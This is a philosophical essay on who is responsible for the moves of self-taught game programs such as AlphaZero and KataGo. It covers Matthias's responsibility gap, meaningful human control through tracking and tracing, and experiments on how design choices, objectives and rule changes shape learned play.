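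Kroll does not think that explaining single outputs would help much. Such explanations may be "just-so" stories that make a bad design look reasonable. He prefers careful testing. In his example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans more often. The correlation could be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and proper testing should lead the lender to reject a model that relies on them.

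AlphaZero's designers assumed that playing against copies of itself would prepare the program for other opponents, and this assumption needs the same scrutiny. Giving up a queen for control of the centre might be associated with winning in self-play only because the copies defend such positions badly. The team could check this by having AlphaZero play 100 games from positions like the one after move 24 against different programs of about the same strength. If the estimate of +0.30 is right, chance would typically move the average result of 100 games by only about 0.08 in either direction. An average of +0.05 would therefore be strong evidence that the network overrates these sacrifices.

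On Kroll's account, DeepMind's team is responsible for its assumptions and tests, and the committee is responsible for judging the program good enough for a team match. He would call it malpractice if they had used an inadequate program without checking it. He compares this with medicine, where nobody expects doctors to foresee every outcome, but they must meet a standard of care. If the team had run good tests and the program had passed, there would be no malpractice, even though the club lost.

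The philosopher Daniel Tigard also thinks that people can remain answerable, because he separates different kinds of responsibility. Sætra (2021) reports in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* that Tigard distinguishes attributability, accountability and answerability. Roughly, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses their character or judgement. People are accountable if others may hold them to certain demands, perhaps with penalties, and answerable if they owe others an explanation of their reasons. Someone who loses one kind of responsibility for an outcome may keep the others.

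The queen sacrifice is not attributable to DeepMind's engineers in this sense, because it does not express anything they believe about chess. If the club asks why the program would give up its queen at all, they can still answer that they scored only the result of the game, and explain why they thought this better than rewarding the program for keeping its pieces. If the club asks why AlphaZero chose the sacrifice over the quiet move, they can show that the search scored the sacrifice at +0.30 and the quiet move at +0.22, but they have no reasons of their own to offer. A human player who had lost in the same way could be asked for her reasons. So the engineers remain answerable for the design after the system has learned, but no longer for the individual move.

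### Acting on someone else's authority

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a political theorist at Østfold University College in Norway, is closer to Samuel and attributes even individual moves to people. He borrows a distinction between "actors" and "authors" from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. An actor may perform an action on an author's behalf, as a representative does, and the author owns the action if the author gave the actor the right to perform it. Sætra thinks machines can be actors but cannot own what they do.

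He therefore concludes that AlphaGo's programmers beat Lee Sedol, and that they deserve the praise for their skill at programming, not at Go. He compares them to a weak person who builds a powered exoskeleton and uses it to defeat the world's strongest man, which would be a real victory if the rules permitted exoskeletons.

This view fits the queen sacrifice well. DeepMind's team authorized AlphaZero to play any legal move, and the sacrifice was legal, so the designers are responsible for it as well as for the program. Sætra also considers how, when and where people use a machine, which makes the committee answerable for entering AlphaZero in the match. Outside games, the limits of a machine's authority are often much less clear.

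Sætra has two replies to the point that nobody could predict such moves. The first is that they are unpredictable only in practice, because a being with much greater mental powers could follow the learning and work out the result. This does little to show that designers are responsible, since responsibility normally depends on what the people involved could have known.

His second reply is that unpredictability would not matter anyway. He imagines a man who points a gun at the street and connects it to a program that picks 0 or 1 at random every minute. The gun fires whenever the program picks 1. If it killed a passer-by, nobody would accept the man's excuse that he had no idea when it would shoot.

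The example is convincing, but it proves less than Sætra wants. It shows that unpredictable details do not excuse people when the general kind of harm was obvious. The gun's owner knew that people used the street, and he could be almost certain that the gun would fire soon, since the chance of it not firing for ten minutes is 1 in 1,024. Only the timing was unpredictable. The same reasoning applies to DeepMind's team and the committee, who knew that AlphaZero might lose a game, though that is a much less serious harm. It does not apply to the makers of a machine that causes a kind of harm they had no reason to expect.

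Sætra also argues from incentives. If unpredictability were an excuse, companies would gain by building machines that nobody can understand, or by pretending that they had. He would hold the designers of opaque systems accountable for any action of those systems unless they can show that it did not result from their design. Like Johnson's argument about pressure on developers, this is a good reason to adopt a rule, but a rule can be worth having even if the people it burdens had little control.

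### Whether everything was put in

Samuel's slogan must mean more than that people built the machine, since Wiener would have had no reason to reject that. If it means that somebody put in each strategy the machine comes to use, it is false, and Samuel's own checkers program is a counterexample. In the abstract of his paper on checkers, Samuel says that he gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. He did not specify the factors' relative weights or even their signs, so he had not told the program whether each factor was good or bad. The program could still learn to outplay him. AlphaZero's designers did not supply even a list of factors.

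The British mathematician Alan Turing, an early proponent of learning machines, required that a machine's makers not decide in advance what it would become. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* quotes his remark that it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grew into a form its makers had intended, which he called "a gross form of cheating".

The slogan can also mean that the output follows from what people put in, together with the machine's calculations and any random numbers. This is true of AlphaZero but too weak to establish control. Someone who writes a program to calculate pi has put in everything that determines the millionth digit, but may have no idea what that digit is. AlphaZero's designers had slightly more influence, because they could have changed the outcome, for example by choosing a different learning rate. But they could not have known which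 learning rate would keep the queen on the board on move 24 of this game.

Samuel also presents a false choice between magic and a mechanical view of people. A die has no will, but one can deny that the thrower intended a six without believing in magic. Showing that a machine has no will rules out the machine as the responsible party, a conclusion Sparrow also reached. It does not show that the programmer intended the result, because perhaps nobody intended it.

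### Responsibility for the process

Defenders of human responsibility can drop the slogan and keep most of their position by arguing that people are responsible for choosing the process that produced the behaviour and the safeguards around it. DeepMind's team chose to train by self-play, to score only the result and to stop testing when it did. It could have barred queen sacrifices, though that would have ruled out the good ones too. The committee could have had a strong player approve any move that gave up more than three pawns' worth of material, if the match rules allowed it. People understood the alternatives in each case, so these choices meet Matthias's own test for control. Johnson mentions a similar view, held by Nagenborg and colleagues, that engineers take on responsibility for risky products by joining the profession.

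This is a much better argument than Samuel's, but even on this argument nobody intended or controlled the sacrifice on move 24, and Matthias was right about that. He also accepted that a company might be at fault for selling a learning elevator without a proper warning, so the two sides disagree less about the process than they first seem to.

On this view, blame also depends little on the result of the game. Suppose two teams skip the same tests and enter similar programs, and one program loses after giving up its queen while the other wins. The teams are equally to blame because they were equally careless. If both had been careful, neither would be to blame, and the losing team would owe the club only an explanation.

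Kroll's charge of malpractice also depends on people knowing what a careful process looks like. Doctors have long experience in deciding what counts as proper care. The designers of the first program of its kind have much less experience, and they can guard only against the kinds of failure they have thought of. The charge is easiest to support in a field that already has accepted tests.

An honest account of the design and testing is probably all a chess club could reasonably ask for. Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case because the families of the soldiers who were trying to surrender would want somebody to answer for the killing itself. They might not be satisfied to learn that a team had tested the aircraft carefully and that a commander had good reasons to switch it on.

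## The view that responsibility must be built in through meaningful human control

Weapons like Sparrow's aircraft became a subject of United Nations talks in the 2010s, and campaigners demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle but lacked a detailed theory of what made control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree with Matthias that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does, but they think people can prevent this through how they design the machine, train its users and divide up the duties around it.

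On this view, people's responsibility for a machine depends on two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Knowing that the machine learns, or that they built it, is not enough to determine whether they are responsible.

### Tracking and tracing

Both conditions come from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process doesn't respond to that reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because the decision to rely on the coin was their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory by treating machines as part of the process through which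 people decide and act.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. "Respond" means that the behaviour would have been different if the reasons or facts had been different, just as a thermometer would have read lower on a colder day. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. In one example, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and makes no mistakes, but only because most of the wolf photographs have snow in the background. It does not track the animals, because it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

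The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that people may fairly react to them, for example with blame, because of those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

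Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, want a human operator to decide shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control can work at a distance. Tracking depends on how the system would behave in different circumstances, and people can acquire the understanding required for tracing well in advance. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control, despite being present.

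Requiring an engineer to approve each of AlphaZero's moves would be nearly useless. She could approve all of them, which would change nothing, or veto the ones that looked wrong to her. Vetoes would probably make it play worse, since it is a far stronger player than she is.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen at the chess club that borrowed AlphaZero. DeepMind's team might know that the program's estimates are less reliable against unfamiliar opponents but regard entering it as the committee's decision, while the committee feels answerable to the members but believes that AlphaZero cannot lose. On Johnson's account, each group would answer for its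 own part, but tracing requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. A frank briefing before the match would probably be enough to meet that requirement.

It is less clear how specific the knowledge has to be. DeepMind's engineers could not have foreseen the queen sacrifice on move 24, but they knew that AlphaZero would play strong, legal chess and sometimes lose. This seems to be enough, since tracing requires only an understanding of a system's capabilities and possible effects, though Matthias would require more specific knowledge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that people can be answerable for a system without being able to explain its outputs. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour is to blame for that decision.

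### Whether AlphaZero tracks its designers' reasons

AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game. If its designers wanted only for it to win, it tracks their reasons almost automatically. A critic could object that meeting a condition this easy cannot be good evidence of control, especially since winning at chess is hardly a moral reason.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that chess makes the condition easy to meet. In their account, the reasons a system must respond to depend on its setting. A self-driving car has to respond to all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not to the laws of war. They also allow people to gain control by simplifying a machine's surroundings, for example by giving automated vehicles their own lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. A chessboard is like a well-separated lane, because no legal move can injure anyone. AlphaZero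 therefore does meet the condition, but this is weak evidence about how a similar program would behave in a hospital or on a battlefield.

Even in chess, the condition is harder to meet than the critic supposes, because people can have reasons that go beyond the result of a single game. For example, the chess club might need only a draw in the last game to win its match, with AlphaZero choosing between two moves.

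| | Win | Draw | Loss | AlphaZero's expected result | Club's chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp move | 50% | 10% | 40% | +0.10 | 60% |
| Quiet move | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.00 | 95% |

AlphaZero would normally play the sharp move. It receives the board position but not the match score, so it tracks only the reason to win games, not the match. It would play the same move whatever the club needed. A human player would choose the quiet move as soon as her captain told her the score.

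People can make up for this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain in a footnote that the whole system of people and machines has to respond to reasons, and that the people in it can be the ones who respond. If DeepMind's team trained a version that scored a draw as +1, the same chances would make the sharp move worth +0.20 and the quiet move +0.90. The team did something similar when it added randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves against Stockfish, since nothing in the training rewarded variety.

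A program can also fail to track the one reason its designers built in. If AlphaZero overrated queen sacrifices because its copies defended badly against them, it would be tracking what wins in self-play, much as the photograph program tracked snow.

A system can track bad reasons as well as good ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon tracks her reasons, and she is clearly to blame. Similarly, if someone secretly used AlphaZero to win an online tournament, the program would do exactly what the cheat wanted, and the cheat would clearly be to blame.

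### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of at least four responsibility gaps. Each affects a different kind of responsibility:

- Culpability means deserving blame for wrongdoing because of what one intended, knew or controlled. There is a gap if an automated car causes an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to tell a patient why she made a diagnosis.
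- Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain their actions to a public forum. They may be unable to do so if they rely on software from a private company that cannot or will not explain it.
- Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals in advance. Managers who think only about a product's technical benefits may not notice that they have this duty.

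Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Large organisations produced culpability gaps long before it, because so many people can contribute to an outcome that it is hard to blame any of them fairly.

A self-taught game player mainly makes moral accountability difficult, because its engineers have no reasons of their own to give for a particular move. Culpability hardly arises, since nobody does wrong when a well-tested program loses a game. Public accountability would matter only if a public body used such a program to make decisions. The engineers could carry out their active duties, such as arranging fair matches and reporting them honestly, without understanding individual moves. None of the four kinds of responsibility covers credit, so they do not help decide who deserves praise for move 37.

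Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, goes further and denies that there is any culpability gap. Khomkhunsorn thinks Matthias wrongly demands full and direct control, when partial or indirect control is enough for blame. If people meant no harm, took proper care and could not have prevented what happened, it was a blameless accident, as when a pedestrian runs out in front of a careful driver. Matthias could answer that calling it an accident only renames his problem, because the makers of a learning machine, unlike the driver, who did not make the pedestrian unpredictable, chose to build something they could not predict.

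Khomkhunsorn is more convincing about the gaps that remain. People who rely heavily on AI can stop seeing its results as their own, and may then forget how others could fairly react to them. Thore Graepel was right to say that AlphaGo's moves were out of the team's hands, and nobody was at risk. The same attitude would be dangerous among people who run a medical system. Khomkhunsorn wants to use tracing to prevent situations in which nobody involved feels responsible.

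Some philosophers think the real problem is a "control gap". As Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) report in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp hold that this gap exists when a machine is riskier than people should tolerate. If the risk is low enough, they consider any remaining harms accidents for which nobody is responsible. By this standard, a club that could tolerate losing one game in a hundred should treat each of AlphaZero's 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish as an accident.

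Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes unusually few mistakes is still responsible for any wrong he does. The comparison is weak because a machine, as they themselves argue, cannot be a wrongdoer. But the standard of tolerable risk concerns only how often the machine fails, so a club that knew nothing about its program could meet it by luck. Tracing would rule this out, because it requires somebody to understand what the program can do.

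### Four properties that engineers can work on

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to work out what to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) therefore propose four properties that are more practical in *Meaningful human control*. Their examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants, but the properties also apply to a chess program.

| Property | What it requires | AlphaZero in a match |
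|---|---|---|
| Explicit domain | People specify where the system can operate and where it ought to, and it stays within those limits | Mostly present: it plays only legal moves, but people must decide which contests it should enter |
| Compatible representations | People and the system represent the task, and each other's abilities, in ways that fit together | Partly present: both represent the pieces and the rules, but people cannot read the reasons behind the network's values, and it has no information about its users |
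| Ability and authority | The people responsible have the skill and the power to control the system | Strong before the match, when the team can retrain the program or change its settings; weak during a game, when few people could improve on its moves |
| Links to responsible people | People can connect the system's actions to decisions by people who knew they were responsible | Partly present: records connect the program to its designers' choices, but nobody's decision corresponds to a single move |

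The first property separates what a system can do from what it ought to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. Similarly, nothing in AlphaZero's code would stop it from playing in an online tournament meant for people.

For the third property, they adopt a rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If the club member at the board had the right to overrule AlphaZero, he would have authority but little ability, and it would be unfair to hold him responsible for its moves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see a similar unfairness in what followed a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. But Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads,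 and the state's authorities had allowed this to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the authorities are partly to blame and owe the public an explanation.

Under the fourth property, people should know that they are responsible when they make a decision, and others should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it. AlphaZero's published record falls slightly short of this because outsiders can't tell whether anyone consciously chose the starting value for untried moves. A log of design decisions would fix this with little effort, but it wouldn't explain the pawn move to d5.

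Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard each of the four properties as necessary and as a matter of degree. They do not claim that the four together are sufficient, and they set no general threshold for how much of each is enough. A system that completely lacked one of them would not be under meaningful human control, but AlphaZero has all four to some extent, so the table does not establish whether it is under such control.

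### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Good design will not prevent every unforeseen harm. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that nobody may be to blame for such a harm but argues that the designers ought to take responsibility for it anyway. Goetze compares this to what people already expect of parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, the parents should apologise, make sure that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. They didn't pour the gravy, but something would be wrong with them if they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might.

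Goetze calls the parents' relationship to the child's behaviour "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. Designers are entangled with learning systems because they choose the training data, the reward, the settings and when to stop training. If the system causes harm, they may have to apologise, compensate the victims, explain what happened and change the system.

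Sparrow had also compared programmers to parents to argue that their responsibility ends. Goetze points out that people still expect something from the parents of an adult who commits a violent crime, such as an expression of remorse or an explanation. If this is right, a program's independence may free its designers from blame but not from all their duties.

An apology for the lost queen would be excessive, but DeepMind's team would owe the club an explanation. If tests showed that the network overrated such sacrifices, the team might also owe an effort to correct it. Goetze's account also helps explain credit. The owner of a dog that rescues a stranger can be proud of it without having planned the rescue, and DeepMind's team can likewise take some credit for move 37 without claiming to have thought of it.

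The account has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the boundary between the designers' agency and the machine's behaviour being unclear, but for AlphaZero the boundary looks fairly clear, since people chose the settings but not the moves. Goetze could reply that how much the settings shaped the moves remains unclear. Second, people can owe a response to something they never controlled, as the parents did at dinner, so taking responsibility afterwards cannot replace tracking and tracing, which are meant to give people control beforehand.

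### Four questions that divide the three views

Matthias, the defenders of designers' responsibility and the supporters of meaningful human control disagree partly about what programs like AlphaZero are like and partly about what responsibility requires. Their disagreement comes down largely to four questions:

1. How far do design choices determine how a program plays? Designers can more easily answer for its play if their choices have large and regular effects on it. If trivial changes to the settings led to completely different play, Matthias's doubts about control would be stronger.
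2. Can people steer a trained program and repair its faults? Tracking requires behaviour to change when people's reasons change. Designers who can find a fault but not remove it have much less control, although they can still withdraw the program.
3. Can people understand what a program has learned? Matthias thought that people can only infer a network's knowledge from tests, while Kroll thinks that careful testing is what matters most. For tracing, somebody must at least be able to find out the program's capabilities and limits.
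4. Does responsibility require prediction? Matthias thinks that the makers must be able to predict what the machine will do, tracing requires only a general understanding of its possible effects, and Sætra denies that unpredictability is an excuse at all. Experiments on game programs can show how much people are able to predict, but they cannot show how much prediction it is fair to demand.

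## How far design choices determine the learned play

Designers can test how much a choice matters by changing it, training the program again and comparing the results. DeepMind and others have done this with the network, the training data, the objective and the rules of the game. Most of these experiments measured the new program's strength, and fewer examined how it played. Style of play matters more for control, since two equally strong programs can play very differently.

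### The network and the "blank slate"

Between the match against Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's team merged AlphaGo's two networks into one with two outputs. It also replaced the plain stacks of convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns at every point on the board, with residual blocks, which add their input back to their output and make very deep networks easier to train.

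Silver and colleagues built four versions of the system, with or without residual blocks and with separate or combined policy and value networks. They trained each version on the same two million self-play games and used AlphaGo Zero's search with all four. Residual blocks raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks raised it by about 600 more. By the standard Elo formula, a player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 games in 100. Both effects are large, although neither design choice encodes a view of how to play Go well.

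The comparison provides little evidence about style, however, because all four networks learned from games that one program had already played. They were learning to copy the same player, and some designs copied it better than others. If each network had generated its own games, they might have ended up with different openings or much the same ones.

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) later tested smaller design choices in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by AlphaZero's method with several additions. Wu removed the additions one at a time and trained each reduced version for about two days. The full version reached a rating of 1,329.

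| Addition removed | What it does | Rating without it | Training time to reach that rating, compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Searches most moves briefly, so as to finish more games, and a quarter of them thoroughly | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training data | 1,276 | 1.25 times |
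| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds a prediction that the program uses only in training | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point | Shows the network where on the board it misjudged a game | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs | Marks features such as stones that the opponent can capture by force, and ends finished games sooner | 1,168 | 1.55 times |

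The largest loss was 190 points, which means the full version would win only about three games in four against the reduced one. The factors multiply to about 9, so the additions mostly made learning faster. Wu admits that the weights on the extra predictions were "mostly guesses" and that he lacked the resources to tune them carefully. He had good reason to expect the predictions to help the program learn, but he could not use them to choose which moves it would learn to play.

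The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes the DeepMind team's description of AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats what a system can do as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero began with a tree search, convolutional layers suited to Go, a representation of the board, the rules, and a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries. Its designers also knew the game, since one of them was the professional Go player Fan Hui.

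Marcus contrasts AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and had no tree search. He suspects that the Atari program would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to what people had built in. He has no experiment to support this, only a guess that DeepMind tried it and did not report the failure.

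AlphaZero and MuZero worked without some of the items on Marcus's list, but both kept the tree search, which is much older than either system. Plaat traces the idea of combining search with a way of evaluating positions to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

Marcus is right that the term "blank slate" is misleading. His argument also supports holding designers responsible, because it shows that the learning depended on people's decisions at every stage. It gives much weaker support to the claim that people determined the play, because the same tree search can be used in an aggressive program or a cautious one.

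Built-in structure also explains some of a program's limits. Marcus complains that AlphaZero could not switch to a board of another size without training from scratch. Wu trained a single KataGo network on boards from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, with varying rules, and it learned to play on all of these sizes. AlphaZero's inflexibility therefore resulted from how its designers set up the training and is not inherent to self-play.

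### Human games or self-play

To see what difference the data made, DeepMind's team trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves from human games on KGS, an online Go server. The self-taught program was the better player within 24 hours. The team then used a separate collection of professional games to test how often each network gave its highest probability to the move the professional had played.

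| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| Self-taught, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-taught, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% |

The similarity between AlphaGo Zero's play and human play is at least as striking as the difference. A network trained without human games ranked the professional's move first in about half of all positions, although a random guess would be right less than 1 per cent of the time for most of a game. The larger self-taught network, which was also much stronger, matched professionals' moves slightly more often. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since many moves in Go, such as saving a large group of stones from capture, are obvious to any competent player. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play", because it predicted fewer human moves than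 a network trained on human games but played better.

The figures don't show how often the human-trained and self-taught networks disagreed with each other. The two smaller networks must have disagreed in at least 5.3 per cent of positions, or about ten moves in a 200-move game, but could have disagreed in far more. The paper is also inconsistent about which was better at predicting who won the professional games, so it would be unwise to rely on that comparison. The human-trained network is better according to the text, but its error in the table is 0.207, against 0.177 for the smaller self-taught network, where lower is better.

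Self-play also led AlphaGo Zero to learn things in a different order from people. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. But it understood ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board, only much later in training, whereas people learn about them early. Designers can alter this order too, as Wu did by marking ladders in KataGo's input.

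The Maia chess networks resemble AlphaZero's network in design, but they learn from human games. Each one is trained on games between people of about the same rating to predict the move that such a player would choose, including the mistakes. A designer can therefore train a program to play like a club player. This is probably the clearest case of people choosing a style in advance, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Maia's designers also changed the objective from winning to imitation.

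### Winning or winning by more

AlphaGo's designers rewarded it for winning, regardless of the margin. Go players count points at the end of the game, so the designers could also have rewarded the program for winning by more.

| | Chance of winning | Average margin | Value if only winning counts | Value with 0.001 added per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 90% | 1 point | 0.900 | 0.901 |
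| Ambitious move | 89% | 20 points | 0.890 | 0.910 |

Suppose a program that is ahead can play a safe move or an ambitious one that gives up 0.01 in winning chances for 19 more points. It plays the safe move if only winning counts, but the ambitious one if the designer also values each point of margin at 0.001 of a win. The choice switches when a point is worth 0.01/19, or about 0.0005, of a win, so even the designer's small reward for margin would make the program play quite differently once it is ahead.

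Narrow victories by programs like AlphaGo do not always mean that the game was close, because the programs are trained with the same reward for any win, whatever the margin. One of the published games from AlphaGo Zero's training, played after 70 hours, ended in a win by half a point.

KataGo does have such a reason. Wu gives it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adds

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

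Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts from the current position, and b is the width of the board. The constant c (unrelated to the c of AlphaZero's search) sets how much the margin matters. Wu set it to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens at both ends, so the term never adds or subtracts more than c.

Suppose that KataGo faces the same two moves on a 19 × 19 board and expects to win by 10 points. On the scale from −1 to +1, winning chances of 90 and 89 per cent are worth 0.80 and 0.78. Putting the average margins straight into the formula, the safe move loses 0.11 because it falls 9 points short of expectations, and the ambitious move gains 0.12. The totals are 0.69 and 0.90, so KataGo plays the ambitious move, and c would have to be below about 0.034 for it to play the safe one. (KataGo really averages over the whole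 range of margins it predicts, which would usually narrow the gap.)

Wu also chose the flattening deliberately, so that the program would improve its score in simple and likely ways without gambling on unlikely, very large wins. In this position, going from 10 points ahead to 20 is worth 0.12, but going from 60 to 70 is worth only 0.014. He added the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing people's games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. In the language of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he changed the objective so that the program would track a reason that an objective based only on winning left out.

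A program can behave oddly when its objective scores different choices equally. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on versions of chess with altered rules. When the rules let players capture their own pieces, it occasionally captured its own queen, mostly for no purpose in positions it was already winning. Its training did not reward winning quickly, so throwing away a queen did not reduce its reward as long as it still won. When stalemating the opponent counted as a win, 37.2 per cent of decisive games ended in stalemate, partly because AlphaZero would often stalemate an opponent it could have checkmated.

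Nobody decided that AlphaZero should treat its queen this way, but the designers chose an objective under which it didn't matter. A small penalty for long games would probably have removed most such moves. People can therefore say fairly precisely which design choice allowed the behaviour.

### Nine changes to the rules of chess

Tomašev and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wanted to know which rule changes would make chess more interesting. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine variants, with the same learning settings. For each variant and for ordinary chess, the trained program then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

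| Rules | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move | Plausible openings (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% | 1.0 |
| No castling in the first 10 moves | 51.0% | 50.4% | 1.4 |
| Pawns move only one square | 51.6% | 50.3% | 82,400 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 53.0% | 51.1% | 4.0 |
| Torpedo: pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 56.8% | 54.0% | 1.3 |
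| Semi-torpedo: pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 53.6% | 50.9% | 54.5 |
| Pawns can move back one square | 51.1% | 50.1% | 107 |
| Pawns can move sideways | 52.8% | 50.5% | 685 |
| Players can capture their own pieces | 52.6% | 50.8% | 1.4 |

White's score is the share of games White won plus half the share drawn. With 1,000 games per variant, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in the second column could easily be due to chance, but the advantage in Torpedo chess is too large for that.

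The last column estimates how many different ways the first 20 moves (10 by each player) might plausibly go. It comes from the entropy of the network's move probabilities,

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over all possible sequences and p is the probability of each one. The number of plausible openings is e^H, which is the number of equally likely sequences that would be just as uncertain. For a single choice between four moves with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the same calculation gives about 2.6 plausible moves.

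At both speeds of play, Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, no castling, and stalemate as a win had the fewest draws, while the one-square and backward-pawn variants had the most. The team plausibly explains that faster pawns make play sharper, a king that cannot castle is harder to protect, and a pawn that can retreat helps the defender more than the attacker. In every variant, longer thinking time led to more draws.

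The rules also changed the style of play. In Torpedo chess, 94 per cent of games included one of the new pawn moves, and in 28.7 per cent a pawn used one to reach the last rank and become another piece. When pawns could move sideways, AlphaZero constantly rearranged them, and sideways moves made up 11.4 per cent of all moves.

People could not have worked all this out by reasoning alone. Before describing their results, Tomašev and colleagues give two opposite predictions for chess without castling. Exposed kings might encourage attacks, or they might make players too worried about a counterattack to try one. Both predictions sound plausible, and the team needed the trained program to learn that the game became more decisive.

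Even a correct general prediction would not have been a reliable guide to particular openings. Banning castling made chess more decisive overall, but it did not make the Dutch Defence, an opening for Black, any better for White. The effect on variety depended on White's first move. In ordinary chess, if White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, AlphaZero strongly favours the Berlin Defence for Black, in which White's main continuation is to castle. Without castling, the number of plausible continuations after this first move rises from 20 billion to 810 billion. If White opens by developing the king's knight instead, the number falls from 6.8 trillion to 2.2 trillion.

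Changing the rules is a powerful way to influence a program, but it is a slightly unfair example of a design choice. DeepMind's designers took the rules of ordinary chess as given, so most of the rules' influence on AlphaZero's play came from the people who developed the game over the centuries. Designers have this kind of influence only when they make up the game themselves, as the variants' designers did.

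### What the game supplies

The variants can even support the view that designers have little influence. The learning settings were the same each time, so the differences in play came from the games. Perhaps a good enough learner discovers how to play whatever game it is given, and its designers deserve no credit or blame for what it finds.

During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered at least five corner sequences that human professionals commonly play, although nobody had shown it any. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one of these, an invasion at the 3-3 point (three lines from each edge). It eventually favoured a variation that professionals had not known.

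An older example is TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained to play backgammon by self-play in the early 1990s. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts that experts at the time met certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting, but TD-Gammon split its two rearmost pieces instead. Computer rollouts, which play a position out many times and compare the results, later confirmed that splitting was better, and it is now the standard choice for three opening rolls. Tesauro did not program this preference, which apparently reflected a fact about backgammon that most experts had missed.

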